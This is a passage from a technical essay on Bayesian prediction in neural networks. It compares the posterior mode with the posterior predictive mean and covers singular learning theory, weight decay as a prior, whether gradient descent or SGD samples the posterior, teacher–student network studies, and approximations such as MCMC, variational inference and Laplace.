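Here $\nu$ is another constant of the model, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation. In a regular model, the mode has the same excess error as the average to this order, which agrees with the squared gap between them being of order $1/n^2$. A single draw from the posterior of such a model has twice the average's excess error, to the same order.

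To see how large $S$ can be, suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated measurements, each with mean square 1, and the model says the outcome is a multiple of exactly one of them, plus noise of variance 1. Suppose also that the true multiple is zero. All 1,000 choices then give the same correct function, so the model is singular, with $\lambda = 1/2$. With equal prior weights and a flat prior on the multiple, the posterior mode picks the measurement that happens to correlate best with the noise. Its excess squared error is $1/n$ times the largest of 1,000 squared standard Gaussian values, and that largest value averages about 12. The posterior predictive mean averages over many measurements, and its expected excess squared error is $1/n$, so the mode's expected excess error is about twelve times as large at any large sample size.

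Watanabe's results concern log loss. In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, a single hypothesis's excess log loss is its squared prediction error divided by $2\sigma^2$. To leading order, the same conversion works for the posterior average, so the excess squared error of the posterior predictive mean is about $2\sigma^2\lambda/n$. Other outcomes, such as yes/no answers, have no such simple conversion.

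Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian averaging and doesn't directly describe stochastic gradient descent. Its results are also for large $n$, though *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the learning coefficient $\lambda$ in guarantees for finite samples. Computing $\lambda$ by hand is feasible only for small models. For larger ones, Levine describes raising the likelihood to the power $1/\ln n$, sampling from the resulting flatter posterior, and measuring how far the average total log loss is above its minimum. The excess is about $\lambda\ln n$, so with a million examples an excess of 1,380 would mean a $\lambda$ of about 100.

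### Checks a practitioner can run

Few of these conditions are easy to verify for a given model, but a practitioner can test the predictions directly.

The simplest test is to refit the model from several starting points and compare the fits' predictions on new inputs, not their parameters or training losses. For two fits that predict $a$ and $b$, the squared error of their average is lower than the mean of their squared errors by exactly $(a-b)^2/4$, whatever the outcome. If the fits predict 10 and 14, the difference is 4. Large disagreement proves that a single fit is less accurate than it could be. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run may have found the same peak or share the same error.

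Resampling tests how sensitive the predictions are to the data by repeatedly drawing $n$ examples from the data set with replacement and refitting the model. In a regular model with the right likelihood and plenty of data, the spread of the refitted predictions is close to the posterior spread. With little data, the two can differ greatly. For one failure in ten tests, the resampled failure rates have variance 0.009, close to the posterior variance of 0.0107. For three passes in three tests, every resample also contains three passes, so every refit gives a failure rate of 0 and the spread is zero, even though the posterior standard deviation is 0.16.

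For a small model, it is better to measure the spread over plausible hypotheses directly by drawing posterior samples. Let $\bar f$ be the average prediction of $S$ independent draws and $V$ the variance of their predictions. The squared difference between the mode prediction and $\bar f$ overestimates the squared gap between the mode prediction and the posterior predictive mean by $V/S$ on average, so subtracting $V/S$ corrects the estimate. Comparing the result with $V$ shows how far the mode's excess error is above the best possible, and comparing it with the noise variance shows whether the difference would be noticeable.

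Katsevich's leading term gives a cheaper estimate without any sampling. With $d$ parameters, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior $g$ at the mode. The posterior mean is then approximately the mode plus the shift

$$-\tfrac12 H^{-1}t, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^3 g}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}\,(H^{-1})_{jk}.$$

Substituting the shift into the expansion, with $H^{-1}$ as the posterior variance, gives an estimate of the gap in any smooth prediction. Katsevich recommends using this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a correction, unless the remainder can also be bounded. It accounts for only one peak of the posterior, and it requires inverting $H$, which rules out large neural networks.

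Detecting a small gap between two predictions takes many held-out cases. If the predictions differ by $g$ and the outcome has standard deviation $s$, the expected difference in squared error is two standard errors from zero after about $16s^2/g^2$ independent cases. If many parts have each failed one of ten tests, separating the mode from the mean takes about 500 further cases. If each has failed 100 of 1,000 tests, it takes about 2.3 million. A gap that needs millions of cases to detect rarely matters for average squared error, although it may matter for the probability of a rare disaster.

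The most informative check is a simulation in which the truth is known. Each of many runs draws a hypothesis from the prior, generates a data set of the real size from it, using the real inputs if possible, and computes both the single-model prediction and the posterior average. It then scores both against that hypothesis's mean prediction, so that noise in the outcomes doesn't hide the difference. For failure rates under a uniform prior, the average excess error after $n$ tests is exactly $1/(6n)$ for the mode and $1/(6(n+2))$ for the mean, so the mode is 20% worse with 10 tests and 2% worse with 100.

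The simulation also tests the code. Averaged over enough simulations, the true posterior predictive mean can't do worse than the single model, so if the computed average does, the approximation to the posterior is faulty. Because the simulation draws the truth from the model, it doesn't show what happens when every hypothesis is wrong. If the network is too large for reliable posterior averages, a smaller version of the same problem can still give a rough idea of how close the single model is. In either case, the single model should come from the training procedure that the practitioner will use, because that procedure may not return the posterior mode.

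## What gradient descent returns

People usually train regression networks by gradient descent on the squared errors plus weight decay. This loss is the negative log posterior of a simple Bayesian model, so its minimum is that model's posterior mode. Some training runs end at the mode, others end at something closer to a random draw from the posterior, and some end at a hypothesis that is neither.

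### Weight decay as a prior

Take the assumptions of the earlier one-parameter regression, Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and apply them to a network, with an independent prior for each parameter. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus the squared distance from the mean divided by twice the variance. Up to a constant, then,

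$$-\ln p(\theta\mid D) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves the minimum where it is and gives the usual training loss:

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + r\sum_j \theta_j^2, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

With a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25 and a prior variance $\tau^2$ of 1, the matching weight decay $r$ is 0.25. Many programs average the squared errors over the $n$ examples instead of summing them, and then the matching coefficient is $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. Keeping that coefficient fixed while collecting ten times as much data has the same effect as dividing the prior variance by ten.

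The loss determines only the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. Multiplying both by 100 leaves the loss unchanged but makes the posterior much flatter, with a density proportional to the 100th root of the original. The posterior predictive mean can then change a lot even though the mode doesn't, so the training loss alone doesn't determine the mean.

A Gaussian prior on the weights can also imply an odd prior on the functions. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu et al., 2025) studies a network that is a linear model in which each coefficient $\beta$ is a product of two weights, $\beta = aw$. For a given $\beta$, the smallest possible value of $a^2+w^2$ is $2|\beta|$, so weight decay on the weights acts as a lasso penalty on the coefficients and sets some of them exactly to zero. This is an extreme case of the mode depending on coordinates,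 because if $a$ and $w$ have Gaussian priors, the prior density of $\beta$ is infinite at 0, and the posterior mode over $\beta$ is therefore 0 whatever the data.

Gradient descent stops moving where the slope of the loss is zero, so a run that converges ends at one of these stationary points. This is usually a local minimum of the loss, which is a local peak of the posterior. It could also be a saddle point, but runs from random starting points rarely end at one because a tiny displacement from a saddle sets the run moving again.

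The learning rate also limits which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, which shrinks it only if $\eta h < 2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a run can't settle in a minimum whose curvature is above 200, however low the minimum is.

### A tall region and a wide one

Suppose a model has one parameter. Its posterior density is 3 on an interval of width 0.1, where every hypothesis predicts 10, and 1 on a separate interval of width 0.7, where every hypothesis predicts 0. Everywhere else the density is negligible, but it rises gently towards the nearer interval.

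The narrow interval has probability 0.3 and the wide one 0.7, so the posterior predictive mean is 3, with an excess error of 21. The density is highest in the narrow interval, so the mode prediction is 10, with an excess error of 70. Predicting 0 would give an excess error of 30.

Inside either interval the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move. A run that starts outside climbs towards the nearer interval and stops once it is inside. Gradient descent doesn't compare the heights or probabilities of the two intervals. If a share $q$ of starting points leads to the narrow interval, one run has an expected excess error of $30 + 40q$. The average prediction over many runs is $10q$, with an excess error of $21 + (10q-3)^2$.

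| Share of runs ending in the narrow interval | Excess error of one run, on average | Average prediction of many runs | Excess error of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 35 | 1.25 | 24.1 |
| 30% | 42 | 3 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| 100% | 70 | 10 | 70 |

In the first row, the starting points are spread evenly over the two intervals. One run then does better than a posterior draw, whose excess error is 42, but the average of many runs misses the optimum. Runs behave like posterior draws only in the second row, where the share of starting points that lead to each region happens to equal that region's posterior probability. Gradient descent reliably returns the mode only in the last row.

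### Surfaces with no peak

A large network can often fit its training data exactly in many different ways. Levine cites a result by Zhang and coauthors that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, including pure noise. Fitting $n$ outcomes exactly imposes $n$ equations on the $k$ parameters, so when $k$ is much larger than $n$, the solutions typically form a surface with $k-n$ dimensions. Without weight decay, the training loss is zero everywhere on that surface, so where gradient descent ends depends on where it starts.

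The smallest example has two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with independent standard Gaussian priors. The outcome is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and the only observation is a noiseless outcome of 2 at the input $(1,1)$. Every pair with $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ fits. The squared error $(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ has the same derivative with respect to each parameter, so each gradient descent step changes both by the same amount and $\theta_1-\theta_2$ never changes.

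Suppose the starting point is drawn from the prior. The difference is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and it still has that distribution at the end of the run. Its posterior distribution is the same, because the sum and the difference are independent under the prior and the data provide information only about the sum. The final parameters are therefore an exact draw from the posterior, although each step is deterministic.

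At the input $(1,0)$ the prediction is $\theta_1$, which has posterior mean 1 and variance 1/2. One run from a random starting point has an expected excess error of 1, twice the minimum, as does any posterior draw. Averaging the predictions from many such runs lowers the error toward 1/2. A single run from $(0,0)$ has an error of exactly 1/2, because it ends at $(1,1)$ and predicts 1.

This changes if the observation of 2 includes Gaussian noise with variance 1. The posterior mean of the sum is then 4/3, because the observation is less reliable and the prior pulls the estimate toward 0. At $(1,0)$ the best prediction is 2/3, and the minimum excess error is also 2/3. Gradient descent without weight decay still fits the observation exactly, so the average over starting points predicts 1. Its excess error is 0.78, and that of a single run is 1.28. Averaging removes the error from the random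 starting points but not the error from fitting the noise, which is the same in every run. Weight decay with $r=1$ removes both errors in a single run, which converges to $(2/3, 2/3)$.

This works because the model is linear in its parameters. In a general network, the zero-loss surface is curved and runs follow curved paths to it, so a run that starts at a prior draw is not guaranteed to end at a posterior draw.

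### Stopping early

Many people stop training before it converges, usually when the error on held-out data stops falling. For a linear model that starts at zero, this has an effect much like weight decay. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ move the parameter a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^t$ of the way to its best-fitting value. With a weight decay penalty of curvature $c$, the minimum lies a fraction $h/(h+c)$ of the way there.

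Early stopping and the penalty give similar results when $c = 1/(\eta t)$. With many small steps and $\eta t = 1$, the parameters cover 9.5% of the distance along a direction with curvature 0.1 under early stopping, and 9.1% under the penalty. Along a direction with curvature 10, they cover nearly 100% and 91%. Both methods keep the parameters near zero in directions that the data barely constrain.

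An unfinished run can therefore predict better than a finished one. In the noisy two-parameter example, a run from $(0,0)$ that stops when the sum reaches 4/3 is at $(2/3,2/3)$, where the right weight decay would put it. A run from a random starting point keeps a fraction $(1-\eta h)^t$ of that starting point in each direction, so stopping early doesn't remove the need to average.

### Very wide networks

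When a network's hidden layers are extremely wide, there is an exact formula for the result of training. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, set out the theory, which Jacot and coauthors began in 2018. It describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the training inputs and outcomes. When the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the prediction at any input $x$ changes at the rate

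$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x) = -\Theta_t(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big), \qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

The function $\Theta$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that changes the prediction at $x'$ also changes the prediction at $x$. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled weights, it is the same for every random starting point and stays constant during training. The equation is then linear, and its solution at the end of training is

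$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The trained function is the initial function plus a correction that cancels the initial function's errors on the training data. The kernel $\Theta$ determines how much the correction changes predictions at other inputs. The initial functions average zero over random starting points, so the trained functions average $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with covariance function $\Theta$, given noiseless data.

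However, the average of infinitely many trained networks may be the posterior mean for the wrong prior. The random initial weights also define a distribution over functions, which in this limit is a Gaussian process with a covariance function $K$ that differs from $\Theta$. Suppose there is one training example, with outcome 2, and one test input. Let $K$ be 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, and let $\Theta$ be 2 at each input and 1.5 between them. The trained networks then average $(1.5/2)\times2=1.5$ at the test input. If the prior is instead the distribution of initial functions, the posterior mean there is $0.5\times2=1$ and the posterior variance is 0.75. Under that prior, predicting 1.5 gives an expected squared error of $0.75+(1.5-1)^2=1$, a third above the minimum of 0.75.

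Zanger and colleagues point out that the spread of the trained networks generally isn't a Bayesian posterior. But if training adjusts only the last layer of weights, $\Theta$ and $K$ coincide, and each run is an exact posterior draw, as in the noiseless two-parameter example.

One limit of the theory is that the formula fits the training outcomes exactly, including their noise. Another is that a constant kernel makes the network behave like a linear model with fixed features, whereas networks in practice learn new features from their data.

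### Stochastic gradient descent as a sampler

Large networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimates are noisy, so at a constant learning rate the parameters keep fluctuating. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) proposes using these fluctuations to sample from the posterior.

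In one dimension the idea is easy to work out. Near a peak where the negative log posterior has curvature $h$, the posterior variance is about $1/h$. Suppose each estimate of the slope has an error with variance $s^2$. One step changes the parameter's variance from $v$ to $(1-\eta h)^2v + \eta^2s^2$, which leaves it unchanged when

$$v \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2h}$$

for small $\eta$. This equals $1/h$ if $\eta s^2 = 2$, so the right learning rate makes the jitter match the posterior.

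With many parameters, one learning rate usually can't give the right variance in every direction. If the model fits the data well, the variance of the slope's error is proportional to the curvature, $s^2 \approx hn/B$ for batches of $B$ examples out of $n$. Then $v \approx \eta n/(2B)$ in every direction, while the posterior variance is $1/h$. A learning rate that gives the right variance of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100 also gives 0.01 in a direction with curvature 1, where the posterior variance is 1. The run therefore explores far too little in the directions that the data constrain least, which are often the directions where hypotheses differ most.

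Langevin dynamics avoids this by using the full slope and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta$ to each step. Replacing $\eta^2s^2$ with $2\eta$ gives $v\approx1/h$ in every direction, so Langevin dynamics samples the posterior when the steps are small and the run is long.

Two other early papers popularized the Bayesian reading. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) argued that the noise drives runs towards broad minima, which hold more posterior probability than sharp ones. In the two-region example, enough noise would move a run from the narrow interval into the wide one. Smith and Le also predicted that the best batch size is proportional to both the learning rate and the number of examples, and observed this in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

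*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and coauthors, 2020) counted how often training from random starting points produced a given set of answers on test images, and compared these frequencies with estimates of the posterior probabilities of the same answers. The two were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude, and the choice of optimizer and its settings mattered less.

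But a close match on a logarithmic scale can hide errors of a factor of two or three in individual probabilities, and such errors change an average weighted by those probabilities. The posterior probabilities were also approximations. A sharper test needs a problem where the optimal error is known.

### A network with a known optimum

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, built such a problem. It is a teacher–student problem of the kind described earlier, in which both networks have one hidden layer and the teacher's weights are random and Gaussian. For $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, the teacher's output is

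$$y = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d} + \sqrt\Delta\,z_k\Big)^2,$$

where the inputs $x$ and the noise values $z_k$ are standard Gaussian and $\Delta$ sets the noise level. Each hidden unit squares its input, which is what makes the problem solvable. Without noise the output is $x^\top S x/d$, where $S=\frac1m\sum_k w_kw_k^\top$, so the network is linear in the matrix $S$, though not in its weights. Averaging the matrices $S$ from several runs is therefore the same as averaging their predictions, while averaging the weights is not.

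They derived a formula for the error of the posterior predictive mean when $d$ is large, $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the number of examples is proportional to $d^2$. The error is scaled to be 1 with no data and 0 when the student has learned the teacher's function exactly. The derivation relies partly on unproved methods from statistical physics, but they designed a fast algorithm whose error closely matched the formula at $d=100$ and $d=200$. Since the optimum can be computed quickly here, computational difficulty would not explain any shortfall of gradient descent.

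The comparison with gradient descent used a width of half the input dimension, so at $d=200$ the student has 100 hidden units and 20,000 weights. Many settings of those weights give the same $S$, which has only about $0.375d^2$, or 15,000, free parameters. According to the formula for the optimum, the error without noise reaches zero at that same number of examples.

Maillard and colleagues drew the students' starting weights from the same distribution as the teacher's and trained them to minimize squared error, without weight decay, until convergence. They measured the error of single runs over 32 data sets, then averaged the results of 64 starting points, over two data sets.

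Without noise, a single run had very nearly twice the optimal error, and the average of the predictions from 64 starting points matched the optimum. Posterior draws would give both results. The optimization problem isn't convex at this width, so nothing guaranteed this outcome. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent from a random start samples the posterior in this model.

Their heuristic explanation resembles the two-parameter example. The data determine one part of $S$, and the rest comes from the starting point and averages out. But the evidence doesn't fully establish the conjecture, because any procedure whose runs had the right mean and variance would produce the same two errors, even if the rest of its distribution were wrong.

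With noise ($\sqrt\Delta = 0.25$), the average of 64 runs was close to the optimum when there were few examples, but moved further from it as the number grew. Beyond about $0.3d^2$ examples (12,000 at $d=200$), every starting point led to the same function, so averaging did not help, and that function had a higher error than the posterior predictive mean. With noisier labels, the starting points began to agree earlier, from about $0.2d^2$ examples when the noise was very large.

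Agreement between runs is weak evidence here too, because the posterior still contains many plausible functions at that point.

In this experiment, even a relatively small amount of weight decay made gradient descent reach the same result from every starting point and raised the error.

### Later results on gradient flow and Adam

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, worked out how training proceeds in nearly the same model, and let the student's width differ from the teacher's. Without weight decay, the final error depended strongly on the variance of the starting weights when there were few enough examples for the student to fit them all exactly. With more examples than that, past the interpolation threshold, the dependence disappeared.

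This suggests that the starting distribution acts as a prior when data are scarce. Maillard and colleagues' student networks started from the teacher's own weight distribution, which is the correct prior, and that may be why their averages were optimal. People who train networks on real data have no teacher whose weight distribution they can copy.

Martin and colleagues found that, with weight decay, the result of training does not depend on the starting point. Their analysis, which makes some simplifying assumptions about long training times, indicates that gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the penalized loss. In this model, gradient descent with weight decay therefore finds the posterior mode, at least for the prior that the weight decay represents. They also showed that, with Langevin noise of the right strength, gradient descent samples from the same posterior that Maillard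 and colleagues used to compute the optimal error.

Their formulas also give the number of examples an oversized student needs. Suppose there is no noise, the teacher's width is half the input dimension $d$, and the student is as wide as the input. The Bayes-optimal prediction needs $0.375d^2$ examples to match the teacher's function exactly. A student trained with vanishingly small weight decay needs about $0.42d^2$. With no weight decay it needs about $0.44d^2$, according to a conjecture that they support with many simulations. At $d=200$ these come to roughly 15,000, 16,900 and 17,500 examples. Training with very weak weight decay therefore leads to a different solution than training with none, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

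With noisy outcomes and little weight decay, the student's error can rise as the number of examples approaches the interpolation threshold, then fall again. Under a correct prior, the expected error of the posterior predictive mean can't rise with more data, because a Bayesian could ignore the extra examples and do no worse than before. Such a rise is therefore evidence that training returns a worse predictor than the posterior predictive mean.

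Defilippis and colleagues found that in quadratic networks at least as wide as the input, the error near this peak grows like $r^{-2/3}$ as the weight decay $r$ shrinks, so making $r$ a thousand times smaller makes the error a hundred times larger. With well-tuned weight decay, the error falls with more data at the same rate as the Bayes-optimal error.

This result and the finding of Maillard and colleagues that weight decay hurts can both hold, because the two groups measured different things. Defilippis and colleagues studied targets dominated by a few strong components, where a penalty that favours simple solutions suits the problem. They also compared rates, which ignore constant factors, so a method with twice the optimal error at every sample size still has the optimal rate.

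#### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the teacher–student analysis to general activation functions and compares Adam with the optimum for 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. It records the lowest test error that Adam reached at any time in training, which slightly understates Adam's error.

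The theory describes two kinds of solution. In one, the student learns combinations of the teacher's weights, but none of its hidden units line up with particular units of the teacher. In the other, which has a lower error, the hidden units do line up. Once there are enough data, the aligned solution has most of the posterior probability.

With equal output weights and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, Adam behaved much like a single posterior draw from the unaligned solution. Its error was about twice that of the posterior mean for that solution, and with plentiful data it missed the better, aligned solution. A Monte Carlo sampler started from random weights also got stuck in the unaligned solution. With tanh units and equal output weights, the sampler reached the aligned solution from a random start, but Adam's error was more than twice that of a posterior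 sample.

For some teachers, Adam or the sampler eventually found the aligned solution, though the training time grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The posterior predictive mean is still the best prediction for these teachers, but nobody yet knows a fast way to compute it.

Nguyen and Barbier studied a teacher whose hidden units differ in importance. It had 100 tanh units on 200 inputs, and the output weight of unit $i$ was proportional to $1/i$. A student can learn only the most important units from a limited data set. At 40,000 examples, an Adam-trained student with fewer units than the teacher had a lower test error than a full-width student, because the extra units fitted noise. The Bayesian student doesn't need its width restricted, because the contributions of units it can't learn from the data average out to roughly zero under the posterior.

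When the student's width was close to the number of units learnable from the data, its error followed the optimal scaling, falling like $1/\sqrt n$ while more units were becoming learnable and like $1/n$ once they all were. Adam failed to learn the weakest units, about 5% of the total, even with a lot of data. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this was due to a basic limit on fast algorithms or to their own training settings. The matching exponents also give little information about the size of the remaining gap.

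### Whether the geometry of the loss predicts the result

Singular learning theory might explain which of many well-fitting solutions training returns, though its results are about Bayesian posteriors. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to $e^{-(nL+\lambda\ln n)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the solution's average log loss per example, and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient, which is smaller for solutions with more near-equivalent neighbours.

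Suppose one solution has a log loss 0.001 higher per example than another, but a learning coefficient smaller by 10. The regions around the two solutions are equally probable when $0.001n = 10\ln n$, which happens at about 117,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, most of the probability is near the simpler solution, and with a million it is near the more accurate one.

Gradient descent has no obvious reason to follow this rule. The volume around a solution affects the posterior directly, but it affects a noiseless run only through the set of starting points that lead to that solution, as in the two-region example. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometric account predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The experiments so far are mixed. In the noiseless quadratic network, the runs had errors like those of posterior draws, but with noisy data they all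 ended at the same function while the posterior remained spread out.

One of Levine's open problems concerns networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. These networks compute products using some of the group's irreducible representations, which are basic ways of writing its elements as matrices. The selection varies with the random seed, and Levine asks for the probability of each selection as a function of the network's width and weight decay. If somebody could also compute the posterior probability of each selection, we could test directly whether gradient descent samples from the posterior in this case by training many networks and counting how often each selection appears.

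## Averaging sampled or separately trained models

One training run often misses the posterior predictive mean, so getting it requires averaging the predictions of many hypotheses. For small models, this average can be computed exactly. For larger ones, people sample from the posterior, approximate it with a simpler distribution, or train the same model several times. These methods differ in how much compute they need and in how they fail. In regression, for example, the popular linearised Laplace approximation gives the same prediction as the trained model.

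### Exact sums and formulas

With one or two parameters, a computer can list hypotheses on a grid, multiply prior by likelihood at each point, and divide by the total. For 2 failures in 15 tests, a grid of ten failure rates from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a posterior mean of 0.173, close to the exact 0.176. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and ten values for each of 20 parameters make $10^{20}$ hypotheses.

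For a few pairs of prior and likelihood, called conjugate, the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior and its mean has a formula. Examples include the Beta posterior for failure rates and linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. With $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, the regression formula takes about $nd^2$ operations, which is manageable for thousands of inputs. A network with nonlinear hidden units has no such formula for all its weights.

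### Sampling with Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one hypothesis to the next by random steps. The rule for the steps ensures that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so the average prediction along the chain approaches the posterior predictive mean. The rule uses only the negative log posterior $U(\theta)$, up to a constant, and usually its gradient, so there is no need to compute $p(D)$.

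Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats $U$ as a landscape and the current hypothesis as a ball that rolls over it without friction:

1. Give the ball a random momentum $r$, with each component drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion for many small steps of size $\epsilon$. In each step, change $r$ by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$, change $\theta$ by $\epsilon r$, then change $r$ by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$ at the new position.
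3. Compare the total energy, $U(\theta)+|r|^2/2$, at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old one.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and every proposal would be accepted. The acceptance test corrects for the error from finite steps, but each small step requires computing the gradient over the whole data set. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the energy error grows with the number of parameters. Keeping the acceptance rate steady then requires smaller steps, so the sampler moves more slowly in larger models.

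Langevin updates, the gradient steps with added noise described earlier, take less computation, but without an acceptance test, finite steps distort the result. With learning rate $\epsilon$ and curvature $h$, the long-run variance is $\frac{1}{h(1-\epsilon h/2)}$ instead of $1/h$, which is 11% too large when $\epsilon h = 0.2$. Estimating the gradient from a random batch of examples saves more time but adds more noise. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports that these batch samplers typically produce draws that are too similar to each other, and that repeated ordinary training usually does better when training time is no concern.

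Goyal, Rongali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates*, run Langevin updates and average the predictions of the last few iterates. They prove that, for convex training losses, this average is Bayes-optimal under squared loss with the right penalty and learning rate. In linear regression on synthetic data, with a prior whose mean and mode differ, averaging beat gradient descent with the ideal penalty.

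The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, and a chain can get stuck near one of them or start in a region of very low probability. Sommer and colleagues therefore first train several networks normally and start a chain from each. A trained network sits at or near a peak, where posterior draws rarely lie, so they discard the first 50,000 steps of each chain. They then run 10,000 more and keep a subset, for example every tenth. Their sampler moves at constant speed, so the slope and the noise change only its direction, and it skips the acceptance test. Each step computes the slope twice, for a total of 120,000 slope computations per chain. The method was up to ten times faster than the same approach with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC.

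This approach can weight the regions wrongly, and longer chains may not fix that. A chain that never leaves its region gives the right average within that region, but its draws don't measure how probable the region is. If every chain contributes the same number of draws, each region's weight in the average is the share of training runs that end there. In the earlier example with a tall, narrow interval and a wide one, the chains' average would be as far off as the average of many training runs.

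### Variational approximation

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution $q$ in a simpler family. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int q(\theta)\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D)}\,d\theta$. In the common "mean-field" version, each parameter has an independent Gaussian distribution. Gradient descent adjusts a mean and a variance for each parameter, which doubles the number of values to store. To predict, one draws sets of weights from $q$ and averages the outputs.

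Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) analyse linear regression with a Gaussian prior in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. If the posterior has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence that variational inference minimises depends on the mean $m$ of the approximation $q$ only through $\tfrac12(\mu-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-m)$, which is smallest at $m=\mu$. The mean prediction under $q$ is therefore exactly the posterior predictive mean.

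The mean-field approximation gets only the variance of the prediction wrong. In the earlier model with two parameters and one noisy observation of their sum, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 2/3 at the input $(1,1)$ and 2 at $(1,-1)$, but the mean-field variance is 1 at both. Mean-field overstates the uncertainty at inputs like the observed one and understates it elsewhere. Odgers and colleagues prove that for this kind of regression, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance averaged over them.

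In a neural network, the mean can be wrong too. The divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so $q$ tends to cover one peak and miss the others. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) tested two variational methods on models of the forces between atoms, using data on titanium dioxide and small organic molecules. Ensembles of ordinary networks did better than both, though training an ensemble can take more computation than training one variational network.

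### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior mode $\hat\theta$, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat\theta$. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces its use in neural networks to David MacKay in 1992. For a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, so people often apply the method only to the last layer or to a few directions.

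There are two ways to predict from this Gaussian. One is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw, and average. The other, the **linearised Laplace** method, first replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the mode:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to each parameter. The Gaussian is centred on $\hat\theta$, so $\theta-\hat\theta$ averages zero, and

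$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)] \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[f_\theta(x)] \approx J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^\top.$$

The average equals the mode prediction for every input and every data set, and the squared error is therefore the same as that of the single fitted model. After 2 failures in 15 tests, the linearised method predicts a failure rate of 0.133 with a standard deviation of 0.088. The standard deviation is useful information, but the best prediction is still 0.176. (In classification the probabilities do change, because converting an uncertain score into a probability is nonlinear, as with the patient whose average risk was 25.9%.)

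Drawing weights and running the real network with them changes the mean but doesn't always improve it. After 10 failures in 100 tests, drawing from the Gaussian gives a probability of 0.0109 that the next two tests both fail. This is closer to the exact 0.0126 than the mode's 0.0100, but still well below it, because a symmetric Gaussian can't represent the posterior's skew.

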